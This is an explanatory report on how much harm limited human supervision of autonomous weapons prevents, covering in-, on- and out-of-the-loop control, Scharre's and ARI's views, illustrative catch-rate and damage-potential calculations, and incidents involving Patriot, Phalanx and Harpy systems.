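# Limited human supervision of autonomous weapons: how much harm it prevents and how much remains

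## What limited human intervention means and what is claimed for it

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mainly guns and missiles that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for a crew to handle shot by shot. Some militaries now want to extend autonomous targeting to ground combat and cities, using software that learns from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote. These weapons can fail and kill people whom nobody meant to attack. The usual safeguard is limited human intervention, which means any human role short of full manual control. A person may set limits before launch, briefly approve each attack, or watch the weapon with the power to stop it. Analysts disagree about how much harm such a limited role prevents.

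This report follows the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in defining an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department dropped the word "human" before "operator" when it revised the 2012 edition, but the new edition defines an operator as a person, so the definition has the same meaning.

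No one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) said that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called autonomy in lethal systems "a half-century-old reality", although both papers were considering much the same older air defences. The official wording may also change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a version of a Bloomberg story on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva.

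### In, on and out of the loop

Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security. He sorts human control by what happens when the machine is ready to act.

With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person to approve the attack. In C-RAM, the American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over bases, radars and computers find and track the incoming round. An operator then checks that the threat is real and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before firing. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a supervising person stops it. The Phalanx gun on US warships can engage incoming missiles this way while the crew watches. With a human out of the loop, no person can watch or stop the weapon while it operates.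 The Harpy, an expendable aircraft that carries a warhead, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dive into a radar when it finds one.

These categories are less clear-cut in practice. US policy calls an in-the-loop weapon "semi-autonomous", not autonomous. The same label covers homing missiles that nobody watches after launch, provided that a person picked the target. Some weapons also move between categories. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with automated defences broadly similar to C-RAM that have an on-the-loop mode for attacks too fast for in-the-loop control. Out-of-the-loop weapons can also involve limited human intervention before launch. Whoever launches a Harpy, for example, chooses the general area and the moment.

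The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose design lets operators end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition assumes that operators can intervene in time, but whether a crew can do so with a given weapon is an empirical question.

### Attacks that nobody intended

Supervision should prevent what are technically called unintended engagements. The Department of Defense defines these as uses of force by the US military against people or property that its commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The definition includes collateral damage (harm to people and property near a target) beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 wording, which Scharre quotes, covered only force that caused damage and mentioned only the operators' intentions. The present wording also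 seems to cover a shot at an unintended target, even if it misses.

Scharre considers three bad outcomes: civilian deaths, friendly fire (an attack on one's own or allied forces) and unwanted escalation. Escalation differs from the other two because it can result from attacking a legitimate enemy target. An autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis could correctly identify an enemy radar, destroy it, and start a war that its owners were trying to avoid. To catch that error, a supervisor has to understand the political situation as well as the picture on the screen.

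The causes of failure are more varied than the outcomes. The department lists human error first, then faulty interaction between people and machines, software mistakes, jamming, decoys and hacking. Supervisors therefore cause some of the failures they have to guard against.

### The claim

Scharre is more confident that human supervision can contain failures than that it can prevent them. A person in or on the loop, he writes, "will not necessarily prevent failures from occurring", and may not learn of a failure until after it has happened, but can then halt the weapon before it repeats the mistake. He calls this the human's role as fail-safe and compares it to the circuit breakers that suspend trading when share prices fall too fast. Each approval separates one attack from the next, so one error need not lead to many. Without a person there, a failing weapon could keep attacking until it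 ran out of ammunition. Supervision should reduce the weapon's damage potential, which is the amount of harm it can do before someone corrects it.

He gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car is moving slowly, an attentive person with a brake and a steering wheel can stop it from running down pedestrian after pedestrian, though perhaps not from having an accident in the first place. For an inattentive driver at highway speed in dense traffic, the same controls are "merely the illusion of control".

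Scharre's main military evidence is the record of the Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile, in Iraq in 2003. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18, in only 11 engagements. People were in the loop both times. He argues that these people failed to prevent either loss but quickly regained control and halted the system, and that an unsupervised Patriot could have shot down far more aircraft. His argument is stronger for the Tornado, which a Patriot mistook for a missile. He thinks Patriots could well have gone on making that mistake, but that the fault behind the F-18 loss was so rare that it would probably not have recurred. "Far more" is a judgment, because there were no unsupervised Patriots in the war to compare with. The evidence that people contained the failures is also mixed. The day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar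 locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it, and the F-18 loss came after the Army had changed its procedures.

### Three versions of it

People who say that a little supervision helps a lot may mean that it prevents most wrong attacks, most of the total harm, or the worst cases, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Supervision prevents most wrong attacks if its catch rate, the share of would-be wrong attacks it stops before they do harm, is above half. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many wrong attacks there would have been without supervision. Accident reports cannot supply that number because investigators study the attacks that went through. Better evidence would come from logs of refused and aborted attacks, if someone later established what the targets really were, or from experiments in which researchers plant wrong targets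 among right ones and count how many wrong attacks the supervisors stop. The count must also include the good attacks that supervisors stop, because a supervisor who vetoed every attack would have a perfect catch rate. The Department of Defense similarly says that minimizing failure does not mean never engaging targets.

The share of total harm prevented can differ greatly from the share of failures caught, because errors vary so much in size. A battery whose software mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles might shoot down twenty of them if nobody were watching. If the crew shuts it down after the first loss, they save 19 of the 20 aircraft, even though they did not catch the one failure before it did harm. Conversely, a supervisor who stops ninety small errors but misses the one that hits a crowded shelter has an excellent catch rate but may have prevented little of the total harm. Evidence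 for a claim about total harm therefore has to estimate the size of each failure with and without the intervention. That requires estimating how long the weapon would otherwise have continued, which nobody observes directly.

The worst cases, such as friendly fire across a whole front, are so rare that a clean record is almost no evidence of safety. In Scharre's example, a weapon with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of friendly fire could still cause hundreds of losses if it encountered friendly forces millions of times in a campaign. Evidence that supervision prevents such cases therefore has to concern how it would do so. Scharre argues that people are idiosyncratic, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, whereas a software flaw is present in every copy of the weapon. This is plausible, but it depends on the supervisor's controls still working when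 the weapon fails. Scharre also raises the possibility that an enemy could hack remotely supervised weapons and disable the means of stopping them at the same time. Tests or near-misses in which many weapons failed together and people still stopped them would be good evidence that supervision can prevent the worst cases.

Scharre argues most directly for the claim about worst cases. He supports the claim about total harm by implication, but he does not estimate what share of that harm supervision prevents, or claim that supervisors prevent most wrong attacks.

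### The denial

ARI holds that on-the-loop supervision "collapses" into rubber-stamping under realistic combat conditions. It blames automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, which worsens as the time to decide shrinks. Machines also act faster than people can think, so, in ARI's view, operators "approve rather than decide". ARI also cites Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who in 2021 drew lessons from air-defence systems and called the human control over them "meaning-less".

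Its main example is again the Patriot. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. The officer directing the units then ordered launchers to ready, having either forgotten or never known that this would trigger an automatic engagement, and the missile hit the F-18.

ARI and Scharre can both use the same two shootdowns as evidence because ARI asks whether the person stopped the wrong shot, while Scharre asks what happened after it. They are also closer than they look on other points. Scharre accepts that operators who trust the machine too much are in the loop "in name only", and ARI quotes him with approval on keeping people in the loop. ARI wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. It presents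 this as a bare minimum, but the number is hard to reconcile with its own remark that at ten seconds or less the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. The remaining dispute is mostly about how often a supervisor in combat is really supervising.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved revised targeting principles that anticipate a move from in-the-loop systems to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If ARI is right, the move would replace a kind of control that can work with one that mostly does not.

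### Two comparisons

How much harm supervision prevents also depends on what it is compared with. One comparison is with the same weapon, using the same sensor and software against the same targets, but without a supervisor. This isolates what the supervisor adds, and Scharre mostly reasons this way. He imagines radar-hunting drones that share a targeting flaw. If a drone needs a remote controller's approval before each strike, it may send one missile astray before the controller halts the rest, whereas a drone that doesn't need approval can keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

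The other comparison is with a weapon that people operate themselves, and this comparison matters more to a government deciding whether to buy the autonomous weapon. A supervisor who halves the harm from a bad weapon may still leave more harm than a human crew would have caused. But crews also kill civilians and allies by mistake. Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a human-controlled one, but he worries about how large its failures could be.

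Both comparisons assume that commanders would use the weapons in the same way, but they may not. Scharre points out that nobody can send a Harpy on patrol, since it does not come back, whereas a recoverable drone is well suited to patrols. Similarly, commanders who trust a supervisor might send a weapon to places where they would not send it unsupervised. Supervision would then reduce the harm per mission but increase the number of risky missions.

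Neither comparison covers harm that the side using the weapon wants. An engagement counts as unintended only if commanders or operators did not intend it, and the limit on acceptable collateral damage also depends partly on the commander's intent. Scharre mentions in passing that people also commit deliberate atrocities, but his argument about failure does not cover them. If a commander orders an attack on civilians, or accepts civilian deaths that an outsider would call excessive, the weapon does not malfunction by carrying out the order, and a supervisor who works for that commander and shares the same aims has no reason to stop it.

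## How to estimate the harm a supervisor prevents

For attacks that nobody intended, the harm a supervisor prevents is the harm the weapon would have done alone minus the harm it does under supervision. Nobody can observe both in the same battle, so any estimate needs a model. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge the effectiveness of human oversight by "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms", which suggests what the model should measure. They tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, not on weapons. The definition still fits, because a supervisor can stop a wrong attack before it does harm or keep a failure that has already done harm from doing more.

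Occurrence and severity need separate calculations. The worked examples use invented figures, purely for illustration, and describe no real weapon.

### One wrong attack at a time

Take a weapon with a human on the loop, which attacks unless a supervisor stops it. The supervisor can stop a wrong attack only if three steps succeed in order. The link has to work, so that the supervisor can see what the weapon is doing and send it commands. The supervisor has to notice the attack and judge it to be wrong. The stop then has to take effect before the weapon does harm. Let *a* be the probability that the link works, *n* the probability that the supervisor notices and judges the attack wrong, given a working link, and *s* the probability that the stop takes effect in time, given that the supervisor has judged the attack wrong. Then:

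catch rate = *a* × *n* × *s*

Here *n* and *s* are conditional probabilities, each calculated only from the cases that passed the previous step. If supervisors with a working link recognize ten wrong attacks and stop seven of them in time, *s* is 0.7, regardless of how many other wrong attacks they did not notice. Multiplying the probabilities is therefore exact even if the steps influence one another.

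*A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness* (Wilkening, 2000) similarly separates the probability that a defence detects, tracks and classifies a warhead from the probability that an interceptor destroys it. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight more finely. In their account, overseers need information, which corresponds roughly to *a*. They must detect the relevant cues and interpret them correctly, which corresponds to *n*. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that works in the circumstances, which corresponds to *s*. If a supervisor sees the mistake but has no authority to overrule the weapon, that lowers *s*, not *n*.

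Suppose the weapon makes 1,000 attacks and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. If the link works for 90% of the wrong attacks (*a* = 0.9), it is down for two of them. If the supervisor recognizes 60% of the other 18 as wrong (*n* = 0.6), about seven go unrecognized. If 70% of the stops for the remaining 11 or so come in time (*s* = 0.7), about three come too late. The catch rate is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378, so the supervisor stops seven or eight wrong attacks and about 12 go ahead.

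The catch rate is low even though none of the three probabilities is especially low, because it is their product. Three steps that each work 80% of the time catch only 51% of wrong attacks, barely enough to say that supervision prevents most of them. To catch 90%, each step would have to work nearly 97% of the time. Improving the step that already works best adds little. In the example, a perfect link would raise the catch rate from 38% to only 42%, whereas a supervisor who recognized 90% of wrong attacks instead of 60% would raise it to 57%.

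A weapon with a human in the loop holds fire until someone approves the attack, so a broken link or a slow supervisor blocks the attack instead of letting it through. A wrong attack goes ahead only if the supervisor approves it. If the supervisor again recognizes 60% of the wrong attacks that come up for approval, and the weapon holds fire for the two that arise while the link is down, about seven of the 20 wrong attacks go ahead instead of 12. But the weapon also holds fire in about 98 of its 980 right attacks, because the link is down for a tenth of them. Limits set before launch reduce the number of wrong attacks that either kind of supervision has to catch.

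### A failure that repeats

Now suppose a launcher with 16 missiles starts to mistake friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. It fires at once and then every 10 seconds, always at a wrong target. The supervisor halts it after 35 seconds. By then the launcher has fired four missiles, at 0, 10, 20 and 30 seconds. Without the supervisor, it would have fired all 16 within two and a half minutes. The supervisor prevented 12 of the 16 wrong shots, or 75%, but not the first one.

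The same supervisor can therefore miss most first errors and still prevent most of a runaway failure. To catch a first error, the supervisor has to recognize the weapon's mistake before the missile hits, often using only the weapon's own display. After a few shots, other evidence may be available, such as a distress call. Scharre points out that the Patriot had neither the sensors nor the reasoning ability to work out that it had shot down a friendly aircraft. A person who hears that an aircraft is missing can connect that report to the Patriot's shot.

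How much this helps depends on how long it takes to halt the weapon compared with how long the weapon takes to run out of ammunition. The table uses the same invented launcher and adds a faster one.

| Time to halt | One shot every 10 seconds | One shot every 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 fired, 15 prevented | 3 fired, 13 prevented |
| 15 seconds | 2 fired, 14 prevented | 8 fired, 8 prevented |
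| 35 seconds | 4 fired, 12 prevented | 16 fired, none prevented |
| 95 seconds | 10 fired, 6 prevented | 16 fired, none prevented |

The 75% figure also assumes that the halt always works. If the link were down in one runaway failure out of ten, and nobody could then stop the launcher, the supervisor would prevent 10.8 wrong shots on average instead of 12. Someone who has misread a display once will also probably misread it again until something else contradicts it, so the chances of missing each wrong shot can't simply be multiplied together. Multiplying them would imply that a supervisor who recognizes 60% of wrong attacks misses four in a row less than 3% of the time, which is probably too low.

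The share of total harm that a supervisor prevents depends on how many failures repeat. With only the 20 isolated errors from the earlier example, the supervisor prevents 38% of wrong shots. Adding one runaway launcher to the same campaign raises the share to 54%, and adding three raises it to 64%. So it matters to Scharre's case that the Tornado error, unlike the F-18 error, could well have recurred. If most real failures were like the F-18 loss, a supervisor who could only limit repetition would prevent little harm.

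A catch rate for individual attacks leaves out the harm people prevent by intervening later. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's results over many tasks and then redesign it, retrain it or change how others use it. For example, an army that withdraws a weapon after one bad mission prevents harm on the next, even if nobody could have stopped the weapon in flight.

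### Damage potential

The launcher example is a simple case of what Scharre calls damage potential. He gives five factors that determine it for a single weapon:

- **Hazard:** the harm that one wrong attack can do. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people is more hazardous to civilians than one that targets only radars or tanks.
- **Time to halt:** this includes any delay in communications and the time a person needs to understand that something is wrong.
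- **Rate of fire:** the speed at which the weapon moves from one attack to the next.
- **Ammunition:** the number of attacks the weapon can make before it is empty.
- **Reach:** the area in which it can find wrong targets.

Scharre gives no formula for combining these factors, but a rough one would multiply the hazard of each attack by the number of attacks the weapon can make before someone halts it. Its ammunition and the number of wrong targets within reach limit how many attacks it can make.

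A weapon's reach affects how much harm it can do even if it can attack only once. Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar whose location the crew knows or suspects, while the Harpy searches for hours. If both had the same warhead and faulty seeker, the Harpy would be more likely to come across something it should not attack. A reusable drone with several missiles could do even more harm, since it could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and attack repeatedly.

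Supervision during the mission changes only one of the five factors, the time to halt. Designers and commanders set the other four beforehand, and their choices can sometimes prevent as much harm as a supervisor would. For example, loading the hypothetical launcher with four missiles instead of 16 would limit a runaway failure to four wrong shots even without a supervisor, but it would also leave only four missiles for a real attack.

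Scharre then adds up the damage potential of all identical weapons in use at the same time, because a flaw in one is probably present in the rest. If ten of the hypothetical launchers failed together and each crew halted its own after 35 seconds, the launchers would fire 40 missiles at wrong targets instead of 160. The crews would still prevent 75% of the wrong shots, but the remaining harm would be ten times as large as with one launcher, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

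A flaw of this kind can stay hidden through many tests. *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, describes an interceptor that reportedly failed a flight test because of a battery problem. Every interceptor of two versions apparently had the same problem, but it had not appeared in earlier, less demanding tests. A targeting flaw would make a weapon attack the wrong thing rather than fail, but it could escape testing in the same way.

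Damage potential includes only attacks, but a failing weapon can cause trouble without attacking. Scharre credits John Borrie, a UN disarmament researcher, with comparing such a weapon to a "mad guard dog". If an armed weapon no longer obeys commands, its owners may have to treat the area around it like a minefield.

### Harm the supervisor adds

The catch rate also leaves out the right attacks that the supervisor wrongly stops. In the first example, the weapon made 980 right attacks. A supervisor who wrongly stopped 5% of them would block 49 right attacks while catching seven or eight wrong ones. Blocking a right attack may only mean a missed opportunity if the weapon hunts targets, but it may let a rocket through if the weapon defends a base. With these numbers, supervision would reduce total harm only if a wrong attack did, on average, more than about six and a half times as much harm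 as blocking a right one.

Training supervisors to be more suspicious does not necessarily solve this, because they may stop more correct attacks as well as more wrong ones. Supervisors can also cause wrong attacks that the weapon would not have made by itself, as the crew did in the F-18 loss. An estimate of net benefit has to subtract all of this from the harm prevented.

A safeguard may also change how people behave. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper by the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that backups can cause accidents because they make a system more complicated and harder to understand, and because people take more risks when they feel protected. If people accept a less reliable machine because a human supervises it, and a less careful supervisor because the machine seems like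 a backup, a model that holds the number of wrong attacks constant will overstate the benefit of supervision.

### Steps that fail together

The formula is exact only for conditional probabilities, and these are hard to obtain. Researchers are more likely to test the link in one trial, the supervisors in a simulator and the stop command somewhere else. If such tests showed that, across all wrong attacks, the link worked in 90%, the supervisor caught 60% and the stop command worked in 70%, multiplying these figures would again give 38%. But the true catch rate could lie anywhere between 20% and 60%. It would be 60% if the link and the stop command failed only in attacks that the supervisor would have missed, and 20% if no two steps failed in the same attack, because the losses of 10%, 40% and 30% would then add up to 80%.

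Overlapping failures therefore do not always worsen the average. They become dangerous when the conditions that disable supervision also make the weapon more likely to attack wrongly. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one event disables several safeguards that seemed independent. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. Its designers had prepared for earthquakes, power cuts and floods, but one earthquake cut off the plant's grid power and caused a tsunami that flooded 12 of its 13 backup generators.

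Jamming could do something similar to a supervised weapon. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 attacks in the first example take place without jamming, and nine of those are wrong. The other 100 take place under jamming, which cuts the link and also confuses the weapon's sensors, and 11 of those are wrong. The link still works in 90% of all attacks, but in only 45% of the wrong ones. The catch rate falls from 38% to 19%, and about 16 of the 20 wrong attacks go ahead instead of 12. The estimate therefore depends on how often the link works during wrong attacks, rather than on its average reliability.

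If jamming only weakens the link, it can also lower *n* and *s*. The supervisor gets a late and incomplete picture, has less time to interpret it, and is probably under more stress because an enemy who jams the link may be about to attack. Tests of attentive supervisors with a clear picture would not measure these effects.

### Rare failures and many exposures

Supervision that catches some wrong attacks makes failures rarer, but an army that uses a weapon often enough will still have them. If each encounter carries a probability *p* of a wrong attack, and the encounters are independent of one another, then the probability of at least one wrong attack in *N* encounters is:

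1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 10% for 1,000 encounters, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99% for 50,000. A supervisor who catches 38% of wrong attacks would lower the chance for 50,000 encounters only to about 96%. The expected number of wrong attacks would fall proportionally more, from five to about three. Such a supervisor is useful but cannot guarantee that no wrong attack will happen, so it matters a great deal whether someone can limit the harm from each one.

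The assumption that failures are independent is a weak point. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (2016) applied the formula to missile defence. If each of five shots has a 95% chance of success, there is a 23% chance that at least one fails. The group warned that treating the failures as unrelated is unrealistic, because the same component might fail in every interceptor or enemy countermeasures might confuse the defence.

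Suppose 100 weapons each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are unrelated, at least one weapon fails on 63% of days, and more than a few rarely fail on the same day. If the weapons share a flaw that some signal triggers one day in a hundred, all 100 fail on that day and none fail on the other 99. Both cases average one failure a day, but supervisors who had handled single failures well would have learned little about how to handle a hundred at once.

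The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable over time even if each one is rare. This is partly because rare events add up over many chances, but he also argued that small faults in a complex system combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, with little slack between one event and the next, the combination can turn into a disaster before people understand it.

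Scharre illustrates the theory with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safeguards had started and the operators had responded, but the underlying problem remained. One valve that should have been open was closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. Another valve had stuck open, and its indicator light had failed. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. They had controls and were paying attention, but they could not choose the right action because they did not know what was wrong.

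Perrow's theory also implies that nobody can be sure of *p*. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a given flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. Over 100 flights, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one loss using the highest estimate and a 0.1% chance using the lowest. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which Scharre takes as a sign that the engineers were closer.

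UNIDIR contrasts Perrow's theory that serious accidents are inevitable with high reliability theory, whose supporters believe that good organization and management can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. The US Navy's submarines are good evidence for high reliability theory. According to testimony that Scharre quotes, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, then started a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. By 2003 it had never lost a submarine that the programme had certified.

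This record is consistent with the formula, because a low enough *p* can keep the total risk small even over decades. The disagreement is about how low organizations can push *p* and whether they can tell when they have succeeded. Scharre thinks it would be effectively impossible to hold every autonomous weapon across many countries to SUBSAFE's standard. UNIDIR also doubts that such methods suit weapons that operate largely without human control, and it concludes that human-machine teams would probably not be enough to prevent lethal accidents. Scharre could accept this conclusion, since he mainly claims that people can limit accidents.

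### What combat has measured

A weapon's design determines its rate of fire, ammunition, range and warhead, so these inputs to the calculations can be established without a war. Armed forces also count known friendly-fire losses. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The two losses in 11 engagements, or 18%, are an error rate for the weapon and its crews together, so they don't show how many wrong attacks the crews prevented or caused. The crews might have stopped no other wrong attacks, or two, or 20, which would mean catch rates of zero, 50% or 91%, and the error rate would still be 18%. The sample is also small, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2% to 52%. But measured against the millions of possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft, two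 losses are a very low rate. Anyone who uses the Patriot record to estimate *p* therefore has to say whether *p* is the risk per shot or per encounter.

Nobody appears to have published combat measurements of *a*, *n* or *s*, or of how often a supervised weapon would have attacked wrongly by itself. Psychologists have measured how often people notice a machine's errors, but mainly in laboratories and simulators. Investigators can reconstruct how long a halt took in a particular accident, but a few accidents cannot show how long one usually takes. The harm supervisors add is also hard to count, because a wrongly stopped shot may leave no trace unless the threat gets through and hits something.

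Human oversight is hard to evaluate outside weapons too, and Gaube and colleagues list its evaluation among the unsolved problems of their field. Exercises with planted targets would narrow the gap in the evidence most if armed forces also jammed the communications link and recorded which step went wrong in each failed stop.

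## Limits fixed before the weapon is released

Limits set before launch can reduce the factors in damage potential that supervision during a mission does not change, and a timer can also cap the time to halt. These limits work without a communications link or anyone watching, but whoever sets them has to predict what the weapon will encounter. Some treaty proposals would make them compulsory.

### What each limit cuts

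| Limit | Factor it cuts | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Reach | Wrong targets inside the area |
| Duration | Reach, because the weapon searches less ground | Wrong targets it meets early |
| Self-deactivation | Time to halt, which cannot exceed the timer | Harm done before the timer runs out |
| Target type | Reach, because fewer objects can trigger an attack, and sometimes hazard | Objects that resemble approved targets |
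| Number of shots | Ammunition | The first wrong shots |

A timer usually runs from activation, whereas the time to halt runs from the start of a failure. The difference hardly matters for a munition that flies for 20 minutes. But an air-defence launcher may stand ready for days, and a timer set for days would not stop a fault from emptying it in two minutes. Limiting the number of shots suits the launcher better. Designers could make it stop after a few shots until a person re-armed it, rather than load fewer missiles. This would keep the remaining missiles available but interrupt the launcher's fire during a real raid.

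For a weapon that searches for targets, a rough estimate of the harm is:

expected wrong attacks = density of look-alikes × area searched × chance of attacking each one

In an invented example, an anti-tank weapon searches 40 square kilometres of farmland with one bulldozer per ten square kilometres, and it attacks 5% of the bulldozers it meets. It meets four bulldozers per flight, so it wrongly attacks one every five flights on average. Restricting the search to ten square kilometres lowers this to one every 20 flights. But if the enemy's tanks are spread evenly, the weapon also finds only a quarter as many of them, and an army that launches four times as many weapons to compensate will hit as many bulldozers as before. Sending the weapon to a place with just as many tanks but a hundredth of the bulldozers would cut wrong attacks by 99% without reducing the number of tanks it finds.

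Small areas and short searches therefore mostly cap what one weapon can do, while a good choice of place or target type improves the ratio of right attacks to wrong ones. Tight limits on area and time also help the commander, who can know 10 square kilometres better than 40 and predict the next ten minutes better than the next three hours.

### A gun that defends its own ship

The crew of a warship controls when its Phalanx gun may fire by setting its mode. On standby, the gun does not fire. In automatic mode, its radar searches around the ship, its computer checks whether an approaching object has the speed and course of a missile that could hit the ship, and the gun fires at any object that does. Because the check is based on how an object moves, it does little to identify the object's owner. The crew stops the gun by taking it out of automatic mode. The gun's short range and small 20 mm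 shells keep the hazard low, but it fires very fast, up to 4,500 rounds a minute according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*.

By choosing the mode, the crew in effect sets a time limit by hand, but keeping the gun off can leave the ship exposed. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The crew put its Phalanx on standby at about 9:08 p.m., according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, and the first missile hit at 9:09. The captain told reporters that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic during the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

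Leaving the gun on has caused accidents too. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away. The gun fired a burst at the chaff and hit the *Missouri*, two or three miles away. The Department of Defense's account, GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, attributes this to a malfunction but doesn't explain what went wrong. It says the gun fired during an Iraqi missile attack, whereas TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* says it fired later that afternoon, during a false alarm that began with smoke from an oil well.

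Whatever set the gun off, its check on target type did not stop it from firing at chaff. Other limits kept the damage small. A former officer of the *Missouri* estimated that four rounds hit the ship. They had lost most of their energy over that distance, so all but one bounced off, and nobody was hurt. But during a gunnery exercise off Virginia in October 1989, the Phalanx on the American ship *El Paso* killed an officer aboard the *Iwo Jima* and injured another sailor, according to the Navy.

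In June 1996 the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* hit an American A-6E attack aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice. Both aviators ejected and survived. *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996) reports that a Japanese investigation blamed errors by the ship's gunnery officer and captain. The newspaper also reported that, soon after the accident, Japanese officials had said the gun's programming should have prevented it from shooting down the plane. If both accounts are right, the ship had a suitable limit and the crew defeated it by mistake. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that help a crew identify a target by sight, which adds supervision where the limits had not been enough.

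These accidents alone don't give a failure rate, which would also require knowing how many hours Phalanx guns have spent in automatic mode and how many friendly ships and aircraft have passed them safely.

### A munition that hunts radars

A Harpy has no crew beside it to switch it off. Before launch, its operators choose the search area and the kinds of radar it may attack. It dives and explodes only when its seeker picks up a matching signal. By most accounts, it destroys itself if it has found nothing by the end of its flight.

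It can therefore strike only once, and its mission has a fixed end. Its restriction on targets is also fairly tight, since few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. But its long search gives it too much reach. A matching signal also does not show whose radar it is, or whether the radar stands in an empty field or beside an apartment block.

Three American weapons suggest how much the search area matters. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from Scharre's think tank, CNAS, describes all three.

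The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service in the early 1980s and which the Navy never used in combat, flew to where its operators estimated that an enemy ship would be. If it found nothing, it searched the area that the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. A ship that can do 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 180 square nautical miles after 15 minutes, and of about 700 after half an hour. Doubling the time since launch therefore quadruples the area in which the missile could find a ship other than its target.

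LOCAAS, a small flying weapon from the 1990s, could travel up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It attacked only objects that matched a library of approved targets, and its tests succeeded. Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they worried that the risk of it attacking the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas or on longer missions. A data link could have let a person check its targets, but it would have raised the weapon's cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

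The Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine that held a torpedo and released it when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. Nobody supervised the mine once it was in place, yet CNAS rates its risk of unintended engagements as extremely low. It sat in deep water, ignored surface ships and listened for a particular type of sound. There was no civilian traffic at that depth, and friendly submarines would know where the mines were. A long mission adds much less risk if the weapon will almost never encounter something it shouldn't attack.

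### The case for limits alone

Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can watch or recall after launch. He borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", where attacks take place, and the "policy loop", where people set the rules for them, and thinks control of the policy loop is enough.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are probably at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. The commander can also load a list of markings for objects the weapon must not strike, require matching readings from several sensors, or add a camera where tanks and heavy civilian machines are both present. Wood points out that this kind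 of planning isn't new. A grenade can't select its target, so a soldier has to consider who might be inside a building before throwing one in.

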